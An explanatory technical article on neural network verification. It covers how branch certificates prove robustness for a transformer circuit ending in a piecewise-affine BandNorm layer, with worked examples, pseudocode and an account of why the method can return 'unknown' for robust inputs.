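# Incomplete branch certificates in neural network verification, and norm-free remedies

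## Verdicts, branches and normalization: the background

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set, including untested ones. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes a small network for which a verifier returned "unknown", although tests at several perturbation sizes had found no errors. The verifier returned "verified" on the same kind of check for a matching network without normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal numbers.

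The check that stalled was a branch certificate, which can be used on networks that compute only with additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and comparisons. One first tries to prove that a small disturbance does not change the outcome of any comparison, and then that the decision stays the same as long as those outcomes do. If the first step fails, the proof stops, even if the disturbance could not have changed the decision.

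### The robustness question

A classifier gives an input x a score for each possible answer, and its decision is the answer with the highest score. The robustness question is whether any change to x within a declared set of small changes alters that decision. Interest in this question comes largely from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the network get them wrong.

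In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) formulate verification as minimizing the margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of a competitor, over all allowed inputs. If the minimum is positive for every competitor, no allowed change to the input can alter the decision.

The set of allowed inputs is normally a ball, meaning all points within a distance ε of the original input x₀. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. In two dimensions the three balls are a diamond, a disc and a square. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains every point reached by changing any or all coordinates by at most 0.1 each. In 64 dimensions, the input can then move a straight-line distance of up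 to 0.8 (0.1 times the square root of 64), so an ℓ∞ radius that looks tiny may allow a fair amount of movement.

A ball contains infinitely many points, so testing can't check them all. Attack algorithms search the ball for an input that flips the decision. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that ball, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might succeed. According to Li and colleagues, attacks overestimate a network's robustness and verification underestimates it, so the true robustness lies between the two estimates.

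### Verified, counterexample, unknown

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it has a proof that the property holds. A counterexample is a concrete input in the allowed set on which the property fails. "Unknown" means the verifier has neither.

The yearly competition for these tools gives a sense of how much verifier developers value each verdict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the seventh edition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 2025 rules. Under those rules, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. "Unknown" earns nothing, like a crash or a timeout. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation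 has to produce the violating input.

Verifiers often reach these verdicts by searching for a counterexample. The competition's specifications describe a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description. Somani does the same with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values to variables satisfies a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. The constraints describe the network and the negated property. If no assignment satisfies them, the property holds everywhere in the declared set. If one does, the solver returns it as the counterexample.

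Two terms sort the methods. A method is sound if whatever it declares verified is true. It is complete if it can verify every true property, given enough time. Soundness is what makes a proof worth having. Completeness bears on what a missing proof tells you: when a complete method has finished without a proof, a counterexample exists, but when an incomplete method fails, either the network isn't robust or the method was too crude to show that it is. (Some of the literature, Li and colleagues included, uses a single verdict "not verified" for both failures, which hides the difference between a counterexample and an "unknown".)

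A sound but incomplete method computes a lower bound on the margin and returns "verified" if the bound is positive and "unknown" otherwise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) brought this approach to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, and researchers are still refining it, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

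A toy case shows how such a method can miss a true property. Let the margin be

m(x) = 1 + max(x, 0) − x

and let x range over the interval from −1 to 3, the ball of radius 2 around x₀ = 1. The crudest bounding method treats each term separately. The term max(x, 0) is at least 0 and the term −x is at least −3, so the margin is at least 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. That is a true statement and a useless one, and the verdict is "unknown". The two worst cases can't happen together, of course, because max(x, 0) equals 0 only when x is zero or negative, and −x equals −3 only when x is 3. Splitting the interval at zero repairs the loss. For x ≥ 0 the margin is 1 + x − x = 1, and for x < 0 it is 1 − x, which is larger than 1. The margin is at least 1 everywhere, and the decision never changes.

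Complete methods work, roughly, by splitting the problem into cases until each one is exact. An early example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimization, and could return either a proof or a counterexample. Exact verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), methods that claim to be sound and complete may also rely on solvers with heuristics that break soundness. Somani's proofs hold for an exact rational-number copy of the network, which is not bit-for-bit identical to the floating-point program that a computer runs.

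### Piecewise-affine functions and their branches

The function max(x, 0) in the toy case is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common activation function (the nonlinear step between a network's affine maps). An affine map multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and adds a constant. ReLU isn't affine, but it consists of two affine pieces: it returns x when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x < 0. LeakyReLU is a close relative:

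LeakyReLU(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and αx if x < 0,

where α is a small positive number. With α = 0.1, an input of −2 gives −0.2 where ReLU would give 0. Both functions are continuous, since their two pieces meet at zero. What changes there is the slope.

A piecewise-affine function is made of finitely many affine pieces, and composing such functions gives another one. A network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs or LeakyReLUs is therefore piecewise-affine. A branch is one combination of answers, across all units, to the question of whether the unit's input is at least zero. Within a branch, each activation multiplies its input by a constant, either 1 or the fixed slope on the negative side, so the whole network is a single affine map.

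The inputs that belong to a branch form a region with flat sides. The first layer's comparisons are linear inequalities in x. Once their outcomes are fixed, the first layer's outputs are affine in x, so the second layer's comparisons are also linear inequalities in x, and so on up the network. Inside the region the margin is affine, and its minimum is easy to find.

There can be too many regions to check one by one. Fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of answers, about a thousand trillion, though many of these may be impossible and a small ball will usually touch only a few. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, calls these combinations activation patterns. Complete solvers search through them and are designed mostly to avoid visiting them all. The branch-certificate method checks only the traced branch, the one that the undisturbed input follows, to try to show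 that the ball never leaves it.

### Transformers and the normalization layer

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual, for each position in the text. The residual starts as a learned vector for the token, and each layer adds something to it. An attention layer gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, applying an affine map, an activation function such as ReLU and a second affine map. In the common layout, written out in *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a normalization layer rescales the input to each attention layer and each MLP but leaves the residual itself unchanged. After the last MLP, one more normalization layer acts on the residual itself. In a language model,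 a final affine map called the unembedding then turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The final residual, r, is the vector just before that last normalization layer.

The usual normalization layer is LayerNorm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives its original purpose as shorter training time. For a vector x with d coordinates, the formula is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

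μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + δ )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, δ is a tiny constant that keeps σ away from zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm is a variant that does not subtract the mean.

Most of this formula causes no difficulty for a verifier. The mean is a sum with fixed weights, and γ and β are constants after training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that all of these can be folded into the neighbouring layers. The division by σ does cause difficulty, because σ depends on x. If we ignore δ, doubling x also doubles μ and σ, so the output does not change. The output of an affine map would change, unless the map were constant along that direction.

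Many solvers for piecewise-affine networks work in linear real arithmetic. Its formulas may add variables, multiply them by constants, compare them, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but they may not multiply two variables together. The normalization u = (xᵢ − μ)/σ breaks this rule. Clearing the fraction gives u·σ = xᵢ − μ, which multiplies two unknowns, and eliminating the square root in σ requires σ·σ. Both products require nonlinear real arithmetic, where solvers are much slower. Somani calls the division and the square root awkward for exact encodings, which seems the right word because encoding them exactly is still possible in principle.

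Liao and colleagues used a solver that accepted quadratic constraints, and they encoded a division elsewhere in the network with one. For LayerNorm, however, they dropped σ and kept only the centring, the learned scale and the learned shift, because dividing by a small variance made the variables hard to bound tightly. Somani instead trained a transformer with Signed L1 BandNorm, a piecewise-affine substitute for LayerNorm. This removes the division and the square root but adds comparisons, which create more branches.

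### Two meanings of "norm", and the property to prove

The word "norm" has two meanings in this literature. In "LayerNorm" and "BandNorm" it is short for normalization, an operation that the network performs on its own activations. In "ℓ∞ norm" it is a measure of a vector's size, which the person doing the verification chooses to define which perturbations count as small. "Norm-free" uses the first meaning, so a norm-free model has no normalization layers. A certificate for such a model still needs a perturbation norm, and the one in Somani's paper uses the ℓ∞ norm throughout.

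The property at issue in the opening case is final-residual robustness. It concerns a circuit, the part of a network that remains when one keeps the connections needed for a task and sets the contributions of all the others to zero. Its statement needs a declared finite set D of inputs and a small set T of candidate tokens. In one of Somani's tasks, for instance, the circuit has to close a quotation, D contains 128 short token sequences, and T contains the single and the double quotation mark. Write r(x) for the circuit's final residual on input x. Write G(r) for the projected decision, meaning the token in T that scores highest after r has passed through the final normalization layer, if there is one, and the unembedding. The property is then:

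for every x in D and every real vector η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)).

The first "every" covers 128 sequences, which a computer could try one by one. The second covers a continuous cube of vectors around each r(x), so checking it requires a proof. The perturbation η acts on an internal vector late in the computation and need not correspond to any change in the text. The property requires only that the decision stay the same, and Somani checks separately whether the decision is correct.

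Adding the perturbation η this late simplifies the problem considerably. For a fixed x, the final residual r(x) is a constant vector, because all the attention layers and MLPs run before η is added. Only the final normalization layer and the unembedding, which is affine, come after it. Without a final normalization layer, every margin is therefore an affine function of η, and the largest safe ε has a closed formula. If the final normalization layer is BandNorm, the margins are piecewise affine in η, and the proof has to handle that layer's branches.

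## Building a branch certificate for a circuit with BandNorm

When a circuit ends in a BandNorm layer, the perturbed final residual passes through only that layer and the affine unembedding before the decision. The perturbation can therefore affect only BandNorm's comparisons, so the first step in building the certificate is to list them.

### What BandNorm computes

Somani designed BandNorm to centre a vector and control its size, as LayerNorm does, using only operations that linear real arithmetic can express. Several simpler designs had already failed. One clamped each coordinate to a fixed range, which kept training stable but destroyed the dynamic range. Another chose its scaling factor from a fixed set of values, so its output jumped whenever the factor changed.

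For a final residual r with d coordinates, BandNorm works as follows.

1. Centre the vector by subtracting its mean from every coordinate: c = r − mean(r).
2. Split c into a positive part p = max(c, 0) and a negative part n = max(−c, 0), coordinate by coordinate. If c = (1, −3, 2), then p = (1, 0, 2) and n = (0, 3, 0), and c = p − n.
3. Add up the coordinates of p to get its mass, which is its ℓ1 norm. If the mass lies in a band between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, leave p alone. If it exceeds U, project p onto the ℓ1 ball of radius U. If it falls short of L, lift the positive coordinates. Treat n the same way, and call the results p′ and n′.
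4. Recombine the parts as z = p′ − n′ and subtract the mean of z from z.
5. Apply the learned scale and shift: BandNorm(r) = γ ⊙ z + β.

Projecting a vector onto a ball means replacing it with the nearest point of the ball, measured in straight-line distance. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the rule for an ℓ1 ball, called soft-thresholding. For a nonnegative vector such as p, the rule is to subtract the same amount λ from every coordinate and set any negative results to zero, with λ chosen so that the result sums to U. For p = (3, 2, 1) and U = 3, λ is 1 and the projection is (2, 1, 0).

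To find λ, we sort the coordinates from largest to smallest. For each j, we subtract U from the sum of the j largest coordinates and divide by j to get a candidate λⱼ. According to the algorithm in *Sparse regular variation* (2019), λ is the candidate for the largest j whose j-th coordinate exceeds λⱼ. In the example, the candidates are 0, 1 and 1. The second coordinate, 2, exceeds its candidate, but the third, 1, does not, so j = 2 and λ = 1. Sorting takes the most time, and *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) gives a worst-case running time on the order of d log d.

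The obvious rule for the lift, which shares the missing mass equally among the positive coordinates, is discontinuous, whereas Somani describes BandNorm as continuous. Suppose L = 1. The rule sends p = (0.4, 0) to (1, 0), but if the second coordinate rises to 0.001, the output jumps to roughly (0.7, 0.3). One rule that works adds min(pᵢ, t) to each coordinate, with a single t chosen so that the mass reaches L, and doubles p if no t is large enough. A coordinate close to zero then receives almost nothing.

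Somani describes the bands most fully in an appendix to the first version of the paper, from May 2026. Neither that version nor the July 2026 revision gives values for L and U. In the revision, Somani also gives no formula for p′ and n′, and says only that a projection or a "bounded lift" controls each side. Anyone rebuilding the layer has to choose these details or look for them in Somani's released code.

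Two facts follow from the definition and save work later. Since the coordinates of c sum to zero, p and n always have the same mass. If both sides use the same limits, they are inside the band together or outside it together. And when they are inside, p′ − n′ is simply c again, so the whole layer reduces to

BandNorm(r) = γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) + β.

Shi and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with this simpler layer in 2020 because the standard deviation loosened their bounds. The standard deviation contains the squares (xᵢ − μ)², and the linear lower bound on such a square is zero whenever xᵢ − μ can take either sign. Removing the standard deviation made their certified bounds much tighter, while accuracy fell slightly on one dataset and rose slightly on the other. BandNorm adds some control over scale to the simpler layer but requires comparisons.

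### The comparisons that define a branch

A BandNorm branch consists of the outcomes of these comparisons:

- for each centred coordinate cᵢ, whether it is at least zero;
- for each side, whether its mass lies below, inside or above the band;
- for a side above the band, which of its coordinates survive the projection and which become zero;
- for a side below the band, whatever comparisons the lift makes. Under the min(pᵢ, t) rule, these are whether each pᵢ exceeds t and whether doubling p is enough to reach L.

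Once these outcomes are fixed, the layer is affine in r. The signs determine which coordinates belong to p, so the mass of p is a sum over a known set. Given the survivors, λ is their sum minus U, divided by their number, which is also affine in r. Since λ does not depend on the order of the survivors, an implementation should record only the set of survivors. Otherwise, two survivors swapping positions in the sorted order would count as a change of branch.

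*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the same construction for a whole ReLU network. Each hidden unit contributes one comparison, and a single forward pass can compute the coefficients of all the comparisons. The same method works for BandNorm if we run the layer once on r and keep track of each intermediate number's coefficients as an affine function of r.

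### When a comparison holds throughout the ball

Each comparison can now be written as a·r + h > 0, where a is a vector of coefficients, h is a number, and a·r is the sum of the products aᵢrᵢ. If a perturbation η changes each coordinate by at most ε, the left side becomes

(a·r + h) + (a₁η₁ + a₂η₂ + … + a_dη_d).

The term aᵢηᵢ is never smaller than −ε|aᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to aᵢ. An ℓ∞ ball lets every coordinate move independently of the others, so all the terms can be at their worst at once. The smallest value in the ball is therefore a·r + h − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The comparison holds throughout the ball exactly when

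a·r + h > ε‖a‖₁.

If this inequality does not hold, the comparison fails or ties at some corner of the cube. Croce and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for every ℓp distance. In that formula, ‖a‖₁ is replaced by ‖a‖₂ for an ℓ2 ball and by ‖a‖∞, the largest absolute value among the coefficients, for an ℓ1 ball.

The sign of a centred coordinate is the simplest case. Written out in terms of r,

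cᵢ = (1 − 1/d) rᵢ − (1/d) × (the sum of the other d − 1 coordinates).

The coefficient of rᵢ has size (d − 1)/d. The other d − 1 coefficients have size 1/d each, and together they also come to (d − 1)/d. The total is 2(d − 1)/d, so a perturbation can move cᵢ by up to

2ε(d − 1)/d.

The worst perturbation moves rᵢ by ε in one direction and every other coordinate by ε in the opposite direction, which moves the mean away from rᵢ. The sign of cᵢ is safe only if |cᵢ| exceeds the resulting change in cᵢ, which is 1.5ε in four dimensions and almost 2ε in high dimensions.

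The mass of a side can change by much more. If k of the d centred coordinates are positive, the mass of p has coefficient 1 − k/d on each of those k coordinates and −k/d on each of the others. The absolute values of these coefficients add up to 2k(d − k)/d. With 64 coordinates, half of them positive, a perturbation of size ε can change the mass by 32ε.

For the projection, λ and pᵢ both contain the mean of r. Subtracting one from the other cancels this mean and leaves a comparison between rᵢ and the average of r over the survivors. The table lists the results, where m is the number of survivors.

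| Comparison | Room at the unperturbed input | Largest change within the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the centred coordinate cᵢ | absolute value of cᵢ | 2ε(d − 1)/d |
| Mass of a side with k coordinates against a band limit | gap between the mass and the limit | 2εk(d − k)/d |
| Coordinate i survives the projection | pᵢ − λ | 2ε(m − 1)/m |
| The projection sets positive coordinate i to zero | λ − pᵢ | 2ε |

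One can test the comparisons separately, because a branch is the set of points where every comparison has its recorded outcome. The ball lies inside the branch exactly when it lies on the correct side of each comparison.

### The two checks, worked on one input

We call the two steps of Somani's procedure the branch check, which covers the comparisons, and the margin check, which covers the decision inside the traced branch. Somani used an SMT solver to prove the conditions, but because they are all linear, we can check each one directly with the formula above.

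For the margin check, let y be the chosen token and t a competitor. Each token has a row of weights in the unembedding, u_y or u_t, and a constant, b_y or b_t. The margin of y over t is

(u_y − u_t)·(γ ⊙ z + β) + b_y − b_t.

Inside the branch, z is affine in r, so the margin is too. If g is the vector of r's coefficients in the margin, then the margin stays positive throughout the ball exactly when its value at the unperturbed residual exceeds ε‖g‖₁. When the masses lie within the band, g is the elementwise product of γ and u_y − u_t, with its mean subtracted from each coordinate.

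Here is an invented example with d = 4, ε = 0.01 and a band from 0.5 to 2. Let the final residual be

r = (2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0.3).

Its mean is 1, so c = (1.0, 0.1, −0.4, −0.7). The positive part is (1.0, 0.1, 0, 0) and the negative part is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.7). Each has mass 1.1, which is inside the band, so there is no projection or lift.

The branch check starts with the signs. With d = 4, a centred coordinate can move by at most 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015, and the coordinate nearest to zero is 0.1, so no sign can change. Two coordinates are positive, so the mass can move by at most 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 2/4 = 0.02. It is 0.6 above the lower limit and 0.9 below the upper one, so all the comparisons hold throughout the ball.

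For the margin check, suppose there is one competitor, with u_y − u_t = (2, 0, 1, −1), and that γ = (1, 1, 1, 2), β = 0 and b_y = b_t. Multiplying by γ gives (2, 0, 1, −2). The mean of that is 0.25, so

g = (1.75, −0.25, 0.75, −2.25), and ‖g‖₁ = 5.

The margin at the unperturbed residual is 2 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.4) + (−2) × (−0.7) = 3.0. A perturbation can lower it by at most 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so the margin stays at or above 2.95 and the input is verified.

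We can confirm the figure with the worst perturbation, η = (−0.01, 0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which moves each coordinate against the sign of its coefficient in g. The residual becomes (1.99, 1.11, 0.59, 0.31), whose mean is still 1. The centred vector is (0.99, 0.11, −0.41, −0.69), and the margin is 1.98 − 0.41 + 1.38 = 2.95.

Dividing the same numbers, instead of comparing them, gives distances. The nearest branch boundary, where c₂ changes sign, is at ε = 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.067. Under the traced branch's affine formula, the margin would reach zero only at ε = 3.0/5 = 0.6. Croce and colleagues prove for ReLU networks that the smaller of these two distances is a safe radius. It is also the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision if the decision boundary is nearer, but only a lower bound on that size if the branch boundary is nearer, as it is here. At ε = 0.07, just past the branch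 boundary, the example fails the branch check and the verdict is "unknown".

### The algorithm

The following pseudocode handles one input. It assumes that T contains the candidate tokens and that no two of them tie at the unperturbed residual.

```
CERTIFY(r, ε):

  # Trace the branch
  H = empty list          # entries (a, h) mean: a·r + h > 0
  run BandNorm on r, keeping each intermediate value
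  as an affine function of r, and add to H:
      the sign of each centred coordinate
      the position of each mass relative to L and U
      if a mass exceeds U:    survivor or zero, for each
                              coordinate on that side
      if a mass is below L:   the comparisons of the lift
  M, q = coefficients with z = M r + q on this branch

  # Branch check
  for each (a, h) in H:
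      if a·r + h <= ε * ‖a‖₁:
          return UNKNOWN

  # Margin check
  y = highest-scoring token in T at r
  for each other token t in T:
      g = transpose(M) (γ ⊙ (u_y − u_t))
      m = score of y at r − score of t at r
      if m <= ε * ‖g‖₁:
          return COUNTEREXAMPLE  r − ε * sign(g)

  return VERIFIED
```

"Unknown" can come only from the branch check. By the time the margin check runs, the affine formula is exact throughout the ball, so a failure there is a real failure: at the corner r − ε·sign(g), the competitor ties with y or beats it. (Whether a tie counts as a changed decision depends on how the network breaks ties, and an implementation should settle that beforehand.)

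Both checks use only the stored weights, additions, multiplications, and divisions by whole numbers. An implementer can convert the weights to exact fractions and run the whole procedure without rounding error. This would not be possible if the checks required a square root.

Verifying the property for a circuit requires running the procedure on the final residual of every input in the declared domain D. The circuit is verified only if every run returns "verified". A single counterexample refutes the property. If there are no counterexamples but at least one run returns "unknown", the property remains undecided.

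### The first verified circuits

Somani first applied the method to a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained on two tasks at once. One is the quotation task already described. The other is to choose the closing bracket, square or curly, that matches the opening one. For each task, D contains all 128 possible inputs.

Somani extracted a circuit for each task, with 3 edges for quotes and 6 for brackets. An edge carries one component's output to another, such as from an MLP to an attention head. Besides final-residual robustness, Somani's verifier checked three properties of each circuit. Projected functional equivalence means that the circuit makes the same projected decision as a short symbolic program on every input in D. Edge necessity means that zeroing the contribution of any single edge changes the decision on at least one input. Task-relevant invariance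 means that the circuit makes the same decision on two inputs that differ only in some respect declared irrelevant to the task.

Somani points out that edge necessity doesn't prove a circuit is as small as possible. It means that no single edge can be deleted, but a quite different and smaller set of edges might also work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats minimality as a separate guarantee, alongside two kinds of robustness, in a set of algorithms that use neural network verifiers to find circuits in vision models.

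All four properties held for both circuits, with robustness at ε = 0.01. Verifying the three that concern only discrete inputs adds less than it might seem to. Ordinary enumeration can settle equivalence on 128 inputs, and Somani says this result mainly tests whether the extraction and solver encoding are correct.

Somani reports verdicts for these two circuits but not the margins of the comparisons, though the coordinate-shift bound gives some idea of them. If the verifier counts every sign as part of the branch, a "verified" at ε = 0.01 means that no centred coordinate in any of the 256 final residuals lay within 0.02(d − 1)/d of zero. That condition is hard to meet by luck, since nothing in the training Somani describes pushed coordinates away from zero, and a matched retrain of the same design failed the branch check on both tasks.

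## Why a robust network can fail the branch check

If the branch-certificate procedure returns "verified", the decision is safe throughout the ball, but it may also be safe throughout the ball if the procedure returns "unknown". Both follow from how the procedure relies on the traced branch.

### Why "verified" is always true

Suppose the procedure returns "verified" for a final residual r and radius ε. Let η be any perturbation whose coordinates all have absolute value at most ε. We need to show that r + η leads to the same decision as r.

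BandNorm first checks the signs of the centred coordinates, each of which is an affine function of the residual everywhere. The branch check showed that a·r + h > ε‖a‖₁ for each sign, and η can lower the left side by at most ε‖a‖₁, so every sign is the same at r + η as at r. BandNorm then compares the masses with their limits. Each mass is a sum over the positive or the negative coordinates, and those sets have not changed, so the formulas traced at r still give the correct masses at r + η. The same inequality then keeps each mass on its side of each limit. The argument repeats for the comparisons inside the projection or the lift, so every comparison has its original outcome and the layer computes the traced affine map at r + η.

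The margin of the chosen token over a competitor at r + η is therefore exactly m + g·η, where m is the margin at r. For every η in the ball, this is at least m − ε‖g‖₁, which is positive because the margin check passed, so the chosen token still wins.

This proves the procedure is sound, but its implementation can still contain bugs. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks whose robustness they could prove by hand and used them to test five leading verifiers. The tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. Exact fractions remove the rounding problems but don't prevent implementation bugs.

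### The distances to the two boundaries

The worked example in the previous section turned the two checks into distances by division. Croce and colleagues define these distances for ReLU networks. In the notation used here, they are:

d_B = the smallest value of (a·r + h) / ‖a‖* over all comparisons (a, h)

d_D = the smallest value of m_t / ‖g_t‖* over all competitors t

Here m_t is the margin over competitor t at r, and g_t is the vector of that margin's coefficients in the traced branch. The norm ‖·‖* is the dual of the perturbation norm. For an ℓ∞ ball, it is the sum of absolute values. The distance from r to the nearest branch boundary is d_B, and the distance from r to the decision boundary of the traced affine piece is d_D. That decision boundary is where the piece's formula gives a tie, even outside the branch.

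Their theorem, which that example already used, has two cases:

- If d_B ≤ d_D, no perturbation smaller than d_B changes the decision.
- If d_D ≤ d_B, the smallest perturbation that changes the decision has size exactly d_D.

Any point less than d_B from r lies in the traced branch, where the affine formula gives the true margins. Any point less than d_D from r has positive margins under that formula. A point that satisfies both conditions therefore gets the same decision as r. When d_D ≤ d_B, the nearest point where the formula gives a tie lies inside the branch or on its edge, so the network also has a tie there, and no smaller perturbation produces one.

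*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the same certified radius for the ℓ2 distance, the smaller of d_B and d_D, under the name "simplex certificate".

The verdicts now depend only on where ε falls:

| Radius | Verdict |
|---|---|
| ε smaller than both d_B and d_D | verified |
| d_D ≤ ε < d_B | counterexample |
| ε ≥ d_B | unknown |

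Computing both distances first would settle some of the cases in the last row. If d_D < d_B ≤ ε, the tie at distance d_D is a real counterexample within the ball, but the procedure stops at the branch check before finding it.

The bound is not tight whenever d_B < d_D, which can happen in two ways. The nearest perturbation that changes the decision may lie in another branch, as in the case Croce and colleagues draw. It may also lie in the traced branch but farther away than the nearest edge. For example, suppose r = (0.01, 1), the branch boundary is where the first coordinate is zero, and the margin equals the second coordinate on both sides. The certified radius is then 0.01, but the true radius is 1, and the tie at (0.01, 0) lies inside the traced branch. Singla and Feizi note that when the nearest such point lies inside the branch, solving one linear program per competitor finds its exact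 distance.

In ordinary networks the bound is almost never exact. Croce and colleagues trained networks of three designs on each of three image datasets and counted the test images for which d_D ≤ d_B in ℓ2 distance. With plain training, the highest share was 1.12%, for a network with one hidden layer that classified traffic signs. For all three convolutional networks it was 0.00%. (Training that enlarges the regions raised the 1.12% to 99.97%, but barely helped the convolutional networks.)

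The gap can be large even after such training. For a digit classifier trained this way, the theorem certified an average radius of 0.22. A different method proved an average of 0.69 for the same network, so the average true radius was at least three times what the theorem certified. An attack needed perturbations averaging 1.69 in size.

### A robust input that gets "unknown"

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the certified and true radii can be. Let the residual be a single number r, and let the margin over the only competitor be

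m(r) = 2 + max(r, 0) − 0.5·max(−r, 0).

The terms max(r, 0) and max(−r, 0) have the same form as the positive and negative parts in BandNorm, but they have different weights here. The margin is 2 + r for r ≥ 0 and 2 + 0.5r for r < 0. Let r = 0.004 and ε = 0.01.

1. The only comparison is whether r is at least zero. It holds at 0.004, so the traced branch is r ≥ 0, with the formula 2 + r. The nearest branch boundary is at zero, so d_B = 0.004.
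2. The branch check compares 0.004 with ε = 0.01 and fails. The verdict is "unknown".
3. The ball runs from −0.006 to 0.014. The margin rises with r on both sides of zero, so its lowest value is at the left end: m(−0.006) = 2 − 0.003 = 1.997. The decision is never close to changing.
4. The margin reaches zero where 2 + 0.5r = 0, at r = −4. The true radius is 4.004, which is 1,001 times the certified radius.

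The procedure is therefore incomplete, because the property is true but the procedure can't prove it, however long it runs. The traced formula also underestimates the true radius. It reaches zero at r = −2, so d_D = 2.004, about half the true value.

Changing the weight 0.5 to 500 shows why a method that uses only the traced branch should return "unknown". For r ≥ 0 the margin is still 2 + r, so d_B and d_D remain 0.004 and 2.004. For r < 0 the margin is now 2 + 500r, which reaches zero at r = −0.004. A perturbation of size 0.008 reaches that point, and one of size 0.01 reaches r = −0.006, where the margin is −1. The original function is therefore robust at ε = 0.01 and the altered one is not. Because the two functions are identical on the traced branch, a method that uses only that branch must return the same verdict for both, and any verdict except "unknown" would be wrong for one of them.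 The altered function also shows that d_D is not safe to use without d_B, since d_D is about 250 times the true radius.

The original function does give an exact answer for some inputs. At r = −3, for example, the margin is 0.5 and the traced formula is 2 + 0.5r. The tie at r = −4 is 1 away and the branch boundary is 3 away, so the certified radius of 1 is the true radius.

### What happens at the boundary

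In the example, both formulas give 2 at r = 0. Neighbouring pieces of any continuous piecewise-affine function agree where they meet, because otherwise the function would jump there. Just past a boundary, the margin is therefore close to its value on the boundary, and if it was positive there, it stays positive. Crossing a boundary never flips a decision unless the margin then falls to zero, and how soon that can happen depends on how steep the next piece is.

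Continuity also means that the certified radius is strictly smaller than the true radius when d_B < d_D. Every point at distance d_B or less has positive margins, and since margins cannot drop suddenly, the decision must hold for some distance beyond d_B.

A jump in the margin would change this. Suppose the margin were 2 + r for r ≥ 0 but −1 + 0.5r for r < 0. The decision would then flip at any negative r. For the input 0.004, the certified radius of 0.004 would be the true radius, so the failed branch check would point to a real danger. Some normalization layers jump, including the design Somani tried and abandoned, which chose its scaling factor from a fixed set. The soundness proof also covers these layers because it doesn't use continuity. But with such a layer, a failed branch check would be a much stronger reason to suspect the decision.

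In BandNorm, a coordinate sometimes crosses zero without changing the layer's formula. While the masses lie within the band, the formula does not depend on the coordinates' signs. The formula also stays the same above the upper limit, because the projection sets any coordinate close to zero to exactly zero, whether it is positive or negative.

The four-dimensional example from the previous section shows how a robust network can fail the branch check. Its certificate stopped at ε ≈ 0.067, where the coordinate 0.1 could change sign. The mass of 1.1 moves by at most 2ε, so it can't leave the band from 0.5 to 2 until ε reaches 0.3. Up to that radius, one affine formula covers the whole ball, and the margin stays at or above 3.0 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The decision is therefore safe for at least four times the certified radius. A procedure that records every sign rejects such inputs because of a comparison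 that has no effect on the output.

### The effect of width

The branch check passes only if every comparison is safe, so more comparisons mean more ways to fail. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, for randomly initialized networks with piecewise-affine activations, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. They then trained fully connected ReLU networks on images of digits and measured this distance at 10,000 random points. Throughout training, the average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, which would be between 0.0004 and 0.0015 for a network with 1,000 neurons.

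Those figures are for whole networks, from the input onwards. A simple calculation illustrates the same tendency for a single BandNorm layer, assuming that the centred coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A perturbation of size ε can change the sign of a coordinate if its absolute value is at most 2ε(d − 1)/d. For ε = 0.01 and d = 768, this threshold is just under 0.02, so each coordinate has about a 1.6% chance of being at risk of a sign change. On average, about 12 of the 768 coordinates are at risk, and the chance that none is at risk is (1 − 0.016)⁷⁶⁸, or about 4 in a million.

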